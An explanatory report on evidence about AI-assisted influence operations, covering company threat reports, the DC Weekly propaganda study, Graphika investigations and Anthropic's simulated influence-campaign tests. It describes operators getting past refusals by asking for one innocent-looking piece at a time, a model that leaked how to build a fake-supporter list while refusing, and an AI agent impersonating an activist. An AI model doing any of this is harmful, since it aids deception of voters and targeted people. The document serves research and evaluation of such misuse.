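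Both conclusions can therefore be true. In 2024, the state-linked groups that Google identified mostly used Gemini for office work, while at least one commercial firm had built something more ambitious with Claude by early 2025. The companies would contradict each other only if Google had claimed that nobody was using AI this way, or if Anthropic had claimed that most operators were.

### Ten times the posts, the same number of readers

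The companies could disagree about uplift even if they had studied the same operator. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine readers per post | 5 | 0.5 |
| Genuine readers per day | 100 | 100 |

An AI company that reads the prompts would see output rise tenfold and could fairly report a large productivity gain, while a platform that counts genuine readers would see no change. If the operator had never been able to write 200 posts a day, someone might also call the increase a new capability.

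Readers per post could fall simply because the accounts have the same few followers as before, who don't read ten times as much when the accounts post ten times as much. Reach grows only if output rises by a larger factor than readers per post fall. If readers per post had dropped from 5 to 2, the operator would have reached 400 people a day.

The operator may also gain even if the campaign reaches no one new. Suppose the 20 posts took five employees and the 200 take one. The labor cost per reader has fallen by four fifths, and the other four employees could each run another campaign. If each of those also drew 100 readers a day, the total would be 500. So if operators use the freed staff to run more campaigns, the problem could grow even though each campaign's AI-written content draws few readers.

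### Influence that doesn't spread

In 2025 Anthropic complained that the Breakout Scale suits viral campaigns, and called for new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration". One example of the problem is a campaign by Iranian exiles, described in Anthropic's 2026 report, in which an AI agent posed as a real activist in conversations with the activist's contacts. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations, compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two, one below the Bangladeshi fake-news feed, because its content had stayed on the group's own media and supporting accounts. But a false headline is probably more persuasive from a trusted friend than from an unknown channel.

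*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a framework that would take account of three more things:

- **Individual human–AI interactions**, such as the conversations between the false activist and his contacts.
- **Community integration**, or how far a fake persona has become an accepted member of a group.
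- **Information inherent to models**, which presumably means propaganda that a model has absorbed and may repeat to its users.

These are sensible things to look for, and an investigator could, for example, count how many real people reply to a persona more than once or check whether a closed group lets it in. The paper also applies the framework to case studies where the Breakout Scale works poorly, and its abstract describes the new measurements as accurate. Their accuracy is hard to establish because nobody has an independent measure of slow influence to check them against.

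Slow influence is hard to observe because much of it happens in private messages, and the targets of a successful persona don't know they have anything to report. If someone's opinion of European regulation worsens over a year, a persona posing as a logistics manager may have contributed, but so may the news or a bad experience with the tax office. Assessing the uplift from AI is another of the paper's goals, but a better measure of an operation's impact wouldn't show how it would have done without AI.

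Investigators can't fully trust public engagement figures, either, because operators can buy fake engagement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies information warfare, did so in an experiment at fairly low cost. Within 72 hours, advertising posts on Instagram had 3.4 times as many fake comments as the centre expected. X let through about a quarter of the expected number, YouTube about a fifth, and TikTok none.

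### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

The best outside evidence on what AI adds comes from DC Weekly, a website that began using AI partway through its operation. The site posed as an American news outlet and published false stories for a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of its posts and analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

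Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From then on, it mostly rewrote stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had generated it.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before the switch. The researchers excluded the last two months before the switch, when output had slumped, because including them would have exaggerated the gain.

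They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that estimates what share of an article, *p<sub>i</sub>*, belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*

Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average across articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that covered all 28 topics, one per article, would still score zero.

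The site's change in sources is better evidence that the model widened the range of what it could do. Before it began using a model, the site relied on outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterward, it could translate Russian reports and add a slant to mainstream American ones. This may have been a new capability for the people running the site, though any propagandist with enough translators and writers could do the same.

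The model seems to have helped choose stories too. Some articles accidentally included scores it had given source material, such as 75 for a Fox News report on alleged abuses by the US tax agency. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used these scores to select articles. If so, at least one influence operation was using a model to make some editorial decisions a year and a half before Anthropic published its first case.

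The researchers tested persuasion in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using twenty of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 between the two periods on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513).

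So quality did not clearly fall as volume grew, but the sample was small, at ten articles from each period. The older articles were copied from professional writers of partisan news, so matching them is a decent result for a model as early as GPT-3.

The researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else when they adopted AI. They also had no visitor figures, and participants read the articles because the survey asked them to, so the study can't show whether readers per article fell as output rose.

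DC Weekly sometimes reached a real audience. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The operators had crafted such stories carefully, and the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. AI could then have helped a false story succeed even if almost nobody read the AI-written articles around it. A count of engagement with those articles would not capture this effect.

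*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, also identifies efficiency gains as a primary concern. It concludes that the usual focus on deceptive deepfakes overlooks broader uses of AI to persuade and distort.

### Cheap content and real viewers

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, studies influence operations as they appear on platforms. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine AI-assisted campaigns that Graphika and others had documented, including CopyCop and DRAGONBRIDGE, which Graphika calls Spamouflage. It found that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but that quality was still low and few real people engaged with it. Typical faults were bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and prompts left in published articles.

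One of the nine, Sneer Review, resembles the operation Anthropic described in 2025. Its accounts on X posted AI-generated comments both for and against China, which led Graphika to suspect that a commercial firm with several clients ran them. The accounts got no engagement except through artificial amplification.

Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, shows how hard engagement is to interpret. It had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that it had failed to gain organic engagement. They may well be right, but people watch many videos without commenting, and outsiders can't tell which views were real.

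Graphika's sample probably makes AI-assisted operations look less competent than they are. Researchers often identify such operations by their mistakes, so a network with fluent text and convincing presenters would be less likely to appear in the report. *Cheap Tricks* is good evidence that many operators produce poor content, but much weaker evidence that all of them do.

Graphika's later work shows that AI-generated commentators can attract real viewers. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) found more than 300 channels and accounts on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. About half used a recurring cast of invented AI pundits, one of whom appeared on 154 channels. Most of the rest were YouTube channels with deepfakes of real people, such as the American broadcaster Rachel Maddow. They drew views and subscribers, some of whom left comments and questions, even though most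 of the YouTube videos were labeled as synthetic or altered.

Sadek and Turner could not confirm that this was an influence operation. Much of the commentary was factual, although pro-China and anti-Western themes recurred. They could not identify the people behind the accounts or establish that the accounts were linked, and they thought some existed to make money. But an influence operator could copy the format, so poor engagement with earlier AI videos does not mean audiences will ignore future ones.

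### What models can do in a simulation

Anthropic's tests of its own models are relevant to what operators could do next. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a simulated influence campaign. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) had introduced an earlier version of this test, which used the same two scenarios and included simulated moderators and users who push back. Both tests used "helpful-only" models.

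| Test | Model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, average share of 70 criteria met | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| September 2026, median score out of 32 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

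Anthropic changed the test between the two cards, so the April percentages and September scores aren't comparable. Its overall judgement also changed. In April, it wrote that Mythos Preview "requires substantial human direction for most operational steps" and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Outside evaluators got consistent results. By September, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model could run a deceptive campaign with little human help, although it had tested this only on simulated users.

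The newer results support the part of Anthropic's 2025 forecast that concerned the models. They don't contradict Google's conclusion, because it was about the models available at the time, used on their own.

An ordinary customer can't get such a campaign just by asking for it. When Anthropic gave the April scenarios to fully trained models, they completed close to 0% of the tasks, mostly because they refused from the start. But a careful operator would ask for one innocent-looking piece at a time. Anthropic tests this separately, using simulated conversations that follow an influence operator's tactics step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time, according to Anthropic's election safeguards update.

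In one example from the September card, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of political supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together.

### Can anyone check the companies' claims?

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, using conversations that outsiders cannot read. A company might understate misuse to make its product look safe, or exaggerate an operator's sophistication to make its models look powerful and its investigators look skilled. There is no sign that Google or Anthropic distorted its findings, but distortion would be hard to detect from their reports alone.

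Outsiders have corroborated parts of some cases. Anthropic began its Central African Republic investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. For the French agency LKM, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites, the X accounts paired with them, and a technical identifier that links them to one account. Anthropic also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. Other investigators can look up these sites and posts, and platforms can check the accounts against their own records.

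This is good evidence that the operations existed and published the material. It doesn't verify that Claude wrote a given post, because only Anthropic has the conversation. It also doesn't show how much of an operation's work Claude did. Even Anthropic could not determine what share of the Russian state outlets' output had passed through Claude. Confirmed cases also can't show what a company failed to detect or chose not to publish.

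Anthropic's 2025 case is harder to check than most of the later ones because the company did not name the firm behind it. Press articles and the AI Incident Database entry retell Anthropic's findings, so they don't independently confirm them. Google reported finding no new capabilities in its users' prompts, a conclusion that is even harder to check because an outsider would have to search the same prompts.

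Outsiders can at least examine how companies document their tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, but Simula did not evaluate the models.

Wack and colleagues put their data in a public archive, so anyone can recount DC Weekly's articles. But they could identify which model had rewritten the articles only because the site's operators had left the model's notices in the text.
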